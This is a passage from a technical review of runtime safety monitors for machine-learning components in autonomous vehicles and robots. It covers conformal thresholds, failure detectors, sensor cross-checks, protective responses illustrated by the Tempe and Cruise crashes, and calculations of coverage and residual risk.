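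An uncertainty score has no fixed meaning until engineers compare it with real errors. *Conformal prediction* is one way to do this. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, engineers have measured its error in 99 scenes kept out of training, and the 90th smallest error is 1.5 metres. If the next scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The true distance therefore lies within 1.5 metres of the estimate at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network gets a wider range.

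The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the scenes carries no information. Successive video images violate it, and so does fog if all the measured scenes were clear. The guarantee also holds only on average over all scenes. If one scene in five is at night, the range could contain the true distance in 98 per cent of daytime scenes but only 58 per cent of night scenes. Missed objects are not covered, because they have no distance estimate to put a range around.

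Engineers can set a monitor's threshold in the same way, using runs in which nothing went wrong. This limits the share of normal runs with a false alarm but not the number of missed faults, so even a monitor that never fires would meet this limit. Lower limits need more data. A limit of 5 per cent takes at least 19 normal runs, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999.

*Adaptive conformal prediction* drops the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the range during operation. Lin and colleagues use it in a monitor that predicts whether a vehicle will come too close to an obstacle within the next five steps. If *δ* is the error rate they aim for, the method updates its working rate *δ*ₜ after each step:

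*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With their values of 0.1 for *δ* and 0.005 for *γ*, a failure lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one failure, which pulls the long-run error rate towards 10 per cent whatever the data look like.

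The guarantee is looser over a short run. Their formula gives a success rate of at least 79.5 per cent over 200 steps, about the length of one run in their first experiment. Failures can also cluster where they do most harm, because the guarantee covers only the average over time. In the experiments, the share of safe steps fell suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

The researchers tested the monitor in simulation, on a small car in a corridor and a race car among other vehicles. They also retrained the trajectory predictor on cases it had got badly wrong. The table compares three versions of the monitor under conditions unlike those in training. In each cell, the first percentage is the share of safety violations caught and the second is the share of alarms that were justified.

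| Condition | Ordinary conformal prediction | Adaptive | Adaptive with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 lidar rays missing | 56 / 85 | 56 / 92 | 94 / 76 |
| Small car, strong lidar noise | 90 / 79 | 96 / 61 | 98 / 79 |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 90 / 67 | 97 / 54 | 98 / 59 |

With missing lidar rays, the adaptive method caught no more violations than the ordinary one, and the improvement came from retraining. For the other vehicles, about four in ten alarms were false even with retraining. The monitor also had the exact position of every obstacle, so these results do not apply to a car whose network fails to detect an obstacle.

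### Monitors that learn from failures

Engineers can also train a second network to recognise the conditions in which the first one fails. For missed objects, they run the detector on labelled images, mark those in which it missed something and train the monitor to tell them apart from the rest. Dario and colleagues cite a monitor of this kind by Rahman and colleagues for missed traffic signs. Engineers choose the monitor's threshold on further labelled images, weighing misses caught against false alarms. The monitor can raise an alarm even when the detector reports no objects, but it can only learn from misses that someone has labelled. It may also fail on the same images as the detector if both use the same camera and similar training data.

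Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, avoid the search for natural failures by creating them. They took 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs, on which a network was 98 per cent accurate, and added haze and blur at five levels each. Haze of strength *ε* replaces each pixel *x* with

(1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*

where *C* is the colour of the haze. The 25 combinations gave 102,750 images. The researchers measured the network's accuracy on each combination and assigned it to one of three modes:

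- above 70 per cent (15 combinations), the car drives normally;
- between 40 and 70 per cent (seven combinations), it limits its speed;
- below 40 per cent (three combinations), it stops or hands over to a person.

A second network then learned to identify the mode from a single image, and was right 92 per cent of the time. Always answering "normal" would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The test was fairly easy, because the test images had the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training images, and versions of the same photograph could appear in both sets.

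The monitor also predicts how reliable the network is under given conditions, not whether it has misread a particular sign. In normal mode, it could accept conditions in which the network misreads almost three signs in ten. Vardal and colleagues chose these limits only as examples, and expect real limits to come from analysing how each level of accuracy affects the car's safety.

Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, trained monitors to predict safety violations a few seconds in advance, using the learned component's behaviour and its operating context, such as weather and nearby traffic. The monitors do not need access to the component's internal values.

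### Rules on consistency over time

A simple rule can replace a trained monitor for detecting flicker. Objects do not vanish from a street within a tenth of a second, so a monitor can compare each list of detected objects with earlier ones. Dario and colleagues cite monitors that check for disappearing objects, sudden label changes, and boxes with implausible sizes or positions.

A rule might fire when a tracked object is missing from three images in a row although it should still be in view. If the network misses a visible object in 5 per cent of images, at random, three misses in a row occur about once in 8,000 images, or once every 13 minutes for each object in view at ten images a second. Requiring a fourth miss would make such alarms 20 times rarer, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover another 1.4 metres before the monitor fired. Misses on a real road tend to come in runs, because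 consecutive images look alike, so engineers have to measure the rate instead of multiplying probabilities.

The rule raises a false alarm if a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and the monitor still requires a detection. But a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer passes every such check.

Kaakai and Raffi propose a similar check of recent outputs to detect when they swing back and forth, and another that extrapolates a trend to predict when an output will leave its permitted range. They had not yet tested either check.

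### Cross-checks between sensors

The lidar monitor for missed objects brakes when the lidar and the network disagree, without determining which is wrong. It often matters which one failed, because a car with a faulty camera might continue slowly using its lidar, while a car with a faulty lidar has lost its monitor. A third source can help to locate the fault, since two sources can only reveal a disagreement.

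Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a camera network, a lidar and a radar, whose errors have standard deviations of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.5 metres. For each pair of sensors, engineers can set the threshold at three standard deviations of the difference between their readings. The camera network now gives 38 metres, the lidar 30.1 and the radar 30.4.

| Pair | Difference | Threshold | Result |
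|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 7.9 m | 4.5 m | Disagree |
| Camera and radar | 7.6 m | 4.7 m | Disagree |
| Lidar and radar | 0.3 m | 1.5 m | Agree |

The camera channel is the only one in both disagreements, so it is probably the faulty one. A four-metre error in that channel would have gone undetected, because the threshold has to allow for the camera's ordinary inaccuracy.

The method assumes that only one channel is wrong. If fog made the camera and the lidar fail in the same way, their measurements would agree and the monitor would wrongly identify the radar as faulty. The monitor must also match measurements of the same vehicle correctly, since two sensors that report different vehicles will disagree even when neither is faulty.

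The cross-check doesn't show whether the camera or the network behind it has failed. This matters because a backup camera would help with a broken image sensor but not, as Ferreira and colleagues note, with a semantic shift such as an overturned truck. If an image quality score indicates that the picture is sharp and normally lit, the network is the more likely cause.

### Monitors for learned robot policies

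Many newer robots use a generative model as their controller, or *policy*. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a short plan of movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, and the model then produces a new plan that overlaps with the old one. Such a robot can fail even when no single output is obviously wrong.

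*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) divides these failures into two classes and gives each its own detector. *Erratic* behaviour, such as switching between going left and right around an obstacle, can cause a collision and needs a fast response. In a *task progression failure*, the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress, or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. There is usually more time to respond to this second class.

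The Sentinel monitor detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much each set of possible plans differs from the previous one where they overlap in time. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The total never falls, so its final value is its highest. If engineers set the threshold so that 95 per cent of successful runs stay below it, the monitor raises a false alarm at some point in only about 5 per cent of similar successful runs.

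Sentinel detects stalled progress by giving a vision-language model a video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit. The model then classifies the run as failing or not. GPT-4o, which the researchers used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that covers the same system, reports that two queries per run were enough in the experiments.

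Sentinel detected over 97 per cent of failures in simulated and real tasks, and 18 per cent more than either detector alone. This is good evidence for separate detectors, because each detects failures that the other, by design, cannot. However, the 5 per cent limit on false alarms applies only to the detector for erratic behaviour. False alarms from the vision-language model add to the total and have no guaranteed limit.

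Results for one policy may not carry over to another. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on two vision-language-action models, with about 80 runs for each combination of model and task. Its own monitor combines a Mahalanobis distance with a consistency check that saves compute by comparing single plans instead of 32 sampled ones, and it raises an alarm if either score is too high. The table shows three of the paper's six real-world tasks. The numbers summarise detection and false alarms over all possible thresholds, and 1 is perfect.

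| Task and model | Sentinel's consistency check | Single-plan check | Mahalanobis distance | Single-plan check or distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

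Sentinel's consistency check performs anywhere from nearly perfectly to very poorly on the same model. The combined monitor is often slightly worse than the better of its two parts, but it avoids the worst results, which is useful when nobody knows in advance how a robot will fail. Consistency checks also only work on some types of model. *FailureSpot* (2026) notes that they cannot run on OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare.

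Several other detectors from 2026 set their thresholds with conformal prediction. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Foresight* (2026) both vary the threshold during a run, because scores drift even when the robot succeeds. Both limit false alarms on successful runs only if new runs resemble those used for calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses cases where this condition fails because the robot's surroundings or instructions have changed since calibration.

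Detecting a failure is easier than identifying its type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a monitor that uses the model's internal values to do both. On a real robot, the best version identified the right type in 57 per cent of cases for tasks it had seen in training. For new tasks, the best result was 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A robot with such a monitor could not yet match its protective action to the type of failure in an unfamiliar task.

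## What should the system do when a monitor fires?

An alarm protects people only if the machine acts on it, but Ferreira and colleagues found that most research on monitors for machine learning does not cover the response. Responses range from ignoring a single output to stopping the machine. Stronger responses deal with more serious faults, but they also disrupt operation more and can create new dangers.

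| Protective action | Faults it suits | What must be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Discard one output | Phantom objects, a single implausible list | The system can manage for a moment with earlier lists |
| Use another source | Wrong position, a broken camera | The second source is ready and does not share the fault |
| Slow down | Late outputs, poor visibility | The danger is still far enough ahead, and traffic behind can slow too |
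| Restrict the mission | Lasting faults such as a dead sensor, or worsening weather | The machine can still do the reduced task safely |
| Hand over to a person | Situations that need judgement, such as a blocked road | The person is attentive and has enough time |
| Stop | Missed objects in the path, loss of reliable perception | There is room to stop, and the place is safe to stand in |

A car that receives ten lists of objects a second can discard one and assume that each known object continues along its last path until the next list arrives. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in that time. This works if the list includes an object that isn't there, but not if it omits a pedestrian, because the car still has no record of the pedestrian. Sometimes the system can make an output less specific instead of discarding it. If a network is uncertain whether an object is a "car" or a "truck",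 Ferreira and colleagues suggest passing on "vehicle".

Using another source can mean switching to a backup camera or removing haze from an image before the network processes it. When the network has no category for an object, however, the advice is to avoid any response that depends on getting a better answer.

Slowing down leaves the fault in place but gives the system more time. With a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h has one second before it must brake fully, while a car at 30 km/h has 2.9 seconds.

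Handing over control and stopping are the usual defaults because engineers struggle to build a simple controller that works without learned perception. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover is dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

### The time budget

Detection, decision and action must all finish while the car still has room to stop. For an obstacle at distance *d*, this means

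*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) ≤ (*d* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*

For the pedestrian with the cardboard, the right-hand side is one second. Suppose that the lidar scans ten times a second, the monitor waits for a second scan to confirm the first, and computing takes 0.05 seconds, about the worst case measured for *Perception Simplex*. Suppose also that the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to reach full force and, to be cautious, that they have no effect before then.

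| Time | Event | Distance to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The pedestrian steps into the path | 30 m |
| 0.10 s | The first scan showing the pedestrian is complete | 28.6 m |
| 0.20 s | A second scan confirms it | 27.2 m |
| 0.25 s | The monitor orders braking | 26.5 m |
| 0.55 s | The brakes reach full force | 22.4 m |
| 2.86 s | The car stops | 6.3 m |

The car has 0.45 seconds to spare. If the monitor waited one second for a person to react, and the person did nothing, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. When there is too little time even for an automatic response, the only remedy is to drive more slowly beforehand, which is why *Perception Simplex* also has a speed limit.

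### A delayed response in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car was travelling at about 71 km/h when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at times as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

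The software then held back its response for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

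Removing the delay might not have been enough. By a rough calculation, instant braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force took 1.4 seconds. With that limit, braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. A designer therefore has to check the whole time budget, including limits set for passengers' comfort.

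The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's software switched this system off whenever the software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Such conflicts are a problem for anyone who adds a monitor to a finished car.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly above 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. Still, a simple braking system would probably have done much better than Uber's software. In draft testimony for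 the US Senate, the NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

Uber later changed its software to brake as hard as it could even when a collision was unavoidable, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

### When to release the brakes

A monitor that has taken control also needs a rule for giving it back. In the deer example from *Perception Simplex*, the monitor releases the brakes as soon as the network detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues point out that the earlier braking is still useful because it reduces the speed of any collision and gives the main software more time to detect the deer.

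A monitor for one fault class should stop intervening once the fault ends, because the planner then has the information it lacked and the monitor cannot make a better decision.

The principle is sound, but the release rule is too simple, because the planner may not respond sensibly to an entry on the list. In Tempe, the woman was on the list for most of the last 5.6 seconds, but with the wrong type and the wrong predicted path. A monitor following this rule would probably have treated her as detected and not braked, although Bansal and colleagues include the crash in the survey that motivates their design. The rule would also turn the brakes on and off as a flickering entry came and went.

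A better rule would keep the brakes on until the obstacle had stayed on the list for several images and the planner had produced a new plan that took it into account. Waiting for three more images would add 0.3 seconds of full braking, which slows the car by about 6.5 km/h. That is a minor drawback on most roads, though it could matter with a lorry close behind. The new plan could still lead the car to hit the deer, so a separate monitor would be needed to catch bad plans for obstacles that remain on the list.

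The monitor must also distinguish an obstacle that has gone from one that its sensor can no longer detect. In *Perception Simplex*, the system releases the brakes when the lidar program stops reporting the obstacle. This is wrong if, for example, a deer is lying too close to the bumper for the roof lidar to detect.

### Moving again after a collision

A similar error injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the first impact, but it detected that something occupied the road ahead and braked. This supports the idea of an obstacle check that ignores object type. Braking when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact,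 would have avoided the collision, but the software sent the brake command about half a second after she entered.

The car stopped with the pedestrian underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped again when its slipping wheels triggered a fault mode. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the movement to software that mistook the collision for a side impact. The car was meant to pull over after many kinds of collision and stay put after others, so the mistake made it pull over when it should have stayed put. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 16 to 160 million kilometres. It changed the software so that the car would stay put in the same situation.

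Pulling over is an example of a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Koopman points out that the risk is not necessarily minimal, despite the name. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that after any collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help and should not move until the system has established where all nearby pedestrians are, including any under the car.

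That seems the right default, because moving can do more harm than waiting. A stationary car may block a lane or be hit from behind, but a car that moves with a person underneath will almost certainly injure them further. The software should need evidence that the space under and around the car is clear before the car moves, since failing to detect anyone there is weak evidence that the space is empty. A car stopped on a railway crossing might be an exception, because waiting there could be worse.

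### When stopped cars cause trouble

Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. That criticism has continued. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the US road safety regulator found a pattern of autonomous cars obstructing first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new state rules, introduced after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, that require licences and emergency response plans.

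A monitor that responds to fog or smoke by stopping the car could also strand a whole fleet at once. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports a similar problem in July 2026, when Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. Even if stopping is safe for each car, it may endanger other people in the city, for instance by delaying an ambulance.

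### Several degraded modes

Some designs avoid a choice between normal driving and an emergency stop by adding *degraded modes*, in which the car continues with fewer functions. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, describe a car with a main driving channel, a simpler safety channel with its own sensors, and an emergency channel that can only brake. It has five modes:

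- **Nominal:** everything works, and the main channel drives.
- **Detour:** the safety channel has a fault, so the main channel drives to the nearest garage.
- **Comfort stop:** the main channel has a fault or the car has left its design domain, so the safety channel pulls over gently.
- **Safe stop:** the main channel's controller or network has also failed, so the safety channel cuts the controller's power and pulls over quickly, or stops in the lane if necessary.
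- **Emergency stop:** neither channel can be relied on, so the car brakes without using its sensors.

In detour mode, the car still drives normally but has lost its protection against the next fault. A car whose obstacle monitor has failed is in the same position and should finish its journey cautiously or stop accepting new journeys.

Fu and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to verify the switching between modes. After more than ten days of computing, it found a deadlock in an early version. The controller could not activate detour mode because the network was full of messages about the fault that required that mode. The researchers fixed the deadlock and verified a final model with over a billion states.

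The proof assumes that the system detects every fault, switches instantly and is safe as soon as it begins a safe stop or an emergency stop. The last assumption is the weakest, because a car that brakes blindly can still hit something before it stops. The proof therefore shows that the car selects the intended mode, but not that the selected action is safe on a particular road.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes adding a remote driver to a parcel van. An onboard monitor stops the van if lidar detects an obstacle within a zone based on the van's speed and steering angle, or if the camera image is too blurred. Unlike the braking in the deer example, this stop ends only when a person releases the van.

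Their scenario shows how the remote driver's response can depend on the cause:

- At a narrow stretch of road, the remote driver selects a slower mode with a smaller zone, which lets the van through.
- When children run into the road, the remote driver waits for them to leave before restarting the van.
- When leaves cover the camera, the remote driver asks the postman to remove them.

The smaller zone is reasonable because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The researchers adjusted the settings so that a full-size vehicle would stop at least one metre before a stationary obstacle, and it did so in track tests at about 5 to 20 km/h. They tested only parts of the scenario at full size and gave no figures for the remote driver's response time.

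Response time matters most when many vehicles need help at once. Suppose one remote driver supervises 20 vans, and each needs three minutes of help every ten hours. The driver then has about six minutes of work an hour. But if smoke stops all 20 vans at once, the last one waits almost an hour. A remote driver can decide when a stopped vehicle should move again, but the vehicle has to be able to wait safely, and the fleet operator needs enough staff for times when one cause stops the whole fleet.

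## How much of the danger do the monitors remove?

A monitor that detects 99 per cent of missed objects removes less than 99 per cent of the danger, because many dangerous failures do not involve missed objects. Engineers therefore need to distinguish *class coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that belong to a class with a monitor, from *detection coverage*, the share of faults within a class that its monitor detects in time. The danger removed also depends on how often the protective action succeeds, since the car may brake and still hit the pedestrian.

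### The residual rate

If every dangerous failure belongs to exactly one class, the rate of dangerous failures that remains is

λ₀ + Σ λᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ*r*ᵢ) + μ

Here λ₀ is the rate in all classes without a monitor, and λᵢ is the rate class *i* would have with its monitor switched off. The monitor's detection coverage is *c*ᵢ, and *r*ᵢ is the share of detected faults for which the protective action prevents the failure. The last term, μ, is the rate of harm that the interventions cause, for instance when a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind.

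In an invented example, a car has 100 dangerous failures per million hours. Missed objects cause 60 of them, wrong positions cause 20 and everything else causes 20. Interventions do no harm, so μ = 0.

| Monitors | Calculation | Failures left per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 |
| Missed objects, *c* = 0.99, *r* = 0.95 | 40 + 60 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) | 43.6 |
| The same with *c* = 0.9999 | 40 + 60 × (1 − 0.9999 × 0.95) | 43.0 |
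| The same with *c* = 0.99, *r* = 0.99 | 40 + 60 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) | 41.2 |
| Missed objects (*c* = 0.99, *r* = 0.95) and wrong positions (*c* = 0.8, *r* = 0.95) | 20 + 3.6 + 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) | 28.4 |

Cutting the detector's misses to a hundredth prevents only 0.6 more failures per million hours. Better braking prevents 2.4, and a mediocre monitor for wrong positions prevents 15.2. Once a monitor is good, engineers usually gain more by monitoring another fault class than by perfecting the detector.

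That conclusion depends on the invented shares. If missed objects caused 95 of the 100 failures and wrong positions only two, the additional monitor would prevent 1.5 of them. Because the real shares are unknown, the formula is better for comparing plans than for predicting a crash rate.

Assuming that μ = 0 also favors the monitors. If one needless emergency stop in 1,000 caused a dangerous collision, the monitor for wrong positions would lose its whole benefit at about 15,200 needless stops per million hours, or one every 66 hours.

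### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues judged their runway monitors by three metrics that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their general form, the metrics compare two versions of a whole system instead of counting images:

- *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
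- *Residual hazard* is how much safer the system would be with a perfect network than it is with the real network and the monitor.
- *Availability cost* is how much less of its task the system completes because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger from the network without a monitor. In the invented example with both monitors, the gain is 71.6 failures per million hours and the residual hazard is 28.4, assuming a perfect network would cause no failures.

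Researchers usually calculate the metrics from labelled images. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 30 of these (60 per cent) along with 76 of the 950 that the network got right. If every error is equally dangerous, the safety gain is 30/1,000 = 0.030, the residual hazard is 0.020 and the availability cost is 0.076.

But missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one in the road. If only ten of the 50 errors could lead to a collision, and the monitor catches two of those, it catches 20 per cent of the dangerous errors. Counting only those errors, the safety gain is 0.002 and the residual hazard is 0.008.

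Guerin and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars into the path of a car with a camera network. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly. They also tested a monitor for a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site.

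| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: errors of the network | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car: collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone: unsafe sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | not relevant |
| Drone: safety of the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not relevant |

The car's monitor caught about three quarters of the errors, with little downside by that measure. It prevented about four of eight collisions, but cut driving time by 80 per cent. The loss was so large because any alarm ended the run, and each run had 220 images. If each image had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 89 per cent of runs would include at least one. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so it would probably lose less driving time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which exaggerates the safety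 gain.

For the drone, false alarms also reduced safety. When the monitor rejects a safe landing site, the drone may have only worse options left, such as opening its parachute wherever it is, so the safety gain can be negative.

The formula's rates count dangerous events, so images are often the wrong unit. Dario and colleagues score each runway image separately, so their results do not show how many complete landings would be unsafe. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an error model for automated driving, is closer to what the formula requires because it links each severity of harm to patterns of missed detections over successive images.

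### Diagnostic coverage

Hardware engineers use a similar measure called *diagnostic coverage*, the share of a part's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. The car safety standard ISO 26262 treats 60 per cent as low, 90 as medium and 99 as high. If a memory chip fails dangerously 100 times in a billion hours and its mechanisms catch 99 per cent of these failures, one uncaught failure per billion hours remains.

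This works for hardware because engineers can list most of the ways a chip fails and measure how well each mechanism handles them. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) discusses faults due to cosmic rays, which engineers can study by exposing a computer to much stronger radiation than it would meet in service, with the same mix of particles. Faults become more frequent, but their mix should stay the same, so the measured coverage should also hold in normal use. The method fails only if faults arrive so fast that one occurs before the computer has finished dealing with the last.

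Engineers can insert artificial bugs into software and count how many a checker detects, but Popov and Strigini point out that this share may be unrelated to the share of real design faults it would detect. The same is true of a neural network's errors. In the simulated braking test of *Perception Simplex*, for example, the artificial misses all occurred in clear air. A real network's misses may occur mostly in rain or fog, which also weaken the lidar that the monitor relies on.

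A network's error rate also depends on the streets, the weather and the latest round of training, whereas a chip fails at a fixed rate per hour. A change in any of these conditions can alter both the number of errors and how many the monitor catches. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, reflects part of this difference. As quoted in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it lists "output insufficiencies" separately from random hardware errors.

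### Why engineers cannot simply multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of the network and the monitor, tested separately, gives the car's miss rate only if the monitor works as well when the network fails as it does on average. In that case, if the network misses 0.59 per cent of pedestrians and the monitor has an average coverage of 94.1 per cent, the car would overlook 0.59 × 0.059, or about 0.035 per cent. The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens when fog affects both.

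| Condition | Pedestrians met | Missed by the network | Monitor's coverage | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900,000 | 900 | 99% | 9 |
| Fog | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,900 | 57% | 2,509 |

Multiplying the miss rates of the network and the monitor predicts that both will miss 348 pedestrians, but the true number is about seven times higher. The monitor's average coverage of 94.1 per cent gives fog a weight of one tenth, the share of pedestrians who appear in fog. But the monitor matters only when the network misses a pedestrian, and 85 per cent of those misses are in fog. Weighted by the network's misses, the monitor's coverage is 57 per cent.

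Popov and Strigini derive the correction. Let *θ* be the network's probability of a miss in a given condition, *c* the monitor's coverage in that condition, and *p* and *c̄* their averages over all encounters. The probability that both miss is

*p*(1 − *c̄*) − cov(*θ*, *c*)

The covariance, cov(*θ*, *c*), is negative when the monitor is weak in the conditions where the network is weak. In the example it is about −0.0022, which accounts for most of the danger. It can also be positive, for instance if a camera network fails mostly at night, when lidar works well. Multiplication would then overstate the danger. Engineers cannot treat the product as a cautious estimate unless they know the sign of the covariance.

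Some published risk figures depend on this kind of assumption. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculate that obstacle detection on slow freight trains could have fewer than one hazardous failure in ten million hours, even with cameras alone. Their design compares three modules with two channels each, and the calculation treats the redundant channels as statistically independent, although fog on the line could affect all six channels.

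### When training makes a monitor less effective

A monitor's coverage can fall even if nobody changes the monitor. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) examined whether further training of a driving controller could cause this. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and saved five versions during training. The network's monitor was a conventional program that tracked objects with lidar and braked when the car came too close to one.

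The researchers tested every version on 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. This design gives a clean measure of coverage, because the monitor is tested on exactly the crashes that the controller would have caused. But it also rules out crashes caused by the monitor, so μ was necessarily zero.

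The table compares the second version with the fifth and last.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

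At every level of traffic, training made the controller alone safer but made the car with the monitor more dangerous. With twice as much traffic, the controller alone had 26 per cent fewer crashes after training, while the car with the monitor had 18 per cent more. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the car's crash rate after training by 39 per cent on average.

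Part of the explanation is that the controller had learned to avoid crashes that the monitor used to prevent. That lowers the monitor's coverage, but it cannot make the car with its monitor less safe. For the total number of crashes to rise, the later version must also have caused more crashes that the monitor could not stop. Popov and Strigini had described in theory how repairing a bug that the checker always caught may introduce one that it misses.

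These simulations do not show how common the effect is. The cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues say their numbers should not be applied to real vehicles. The increase in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance, although the direction was the same at all four levels. With the monitor, the last version was also safer than the first. Still, the experiment refutes the assumption that a better controller always makes a monitored car safer. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned component.

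A monitor with a proof is less exposed to this problem. If the lidar program finds every large enough obstacle in clear air, retraining the network does not change that. But retraining can change how many of the remaining misses involve small obstacles or fog, which the proof does not cover, so engineers still have to remeasure the overall coverage.

### How many faults a test needs

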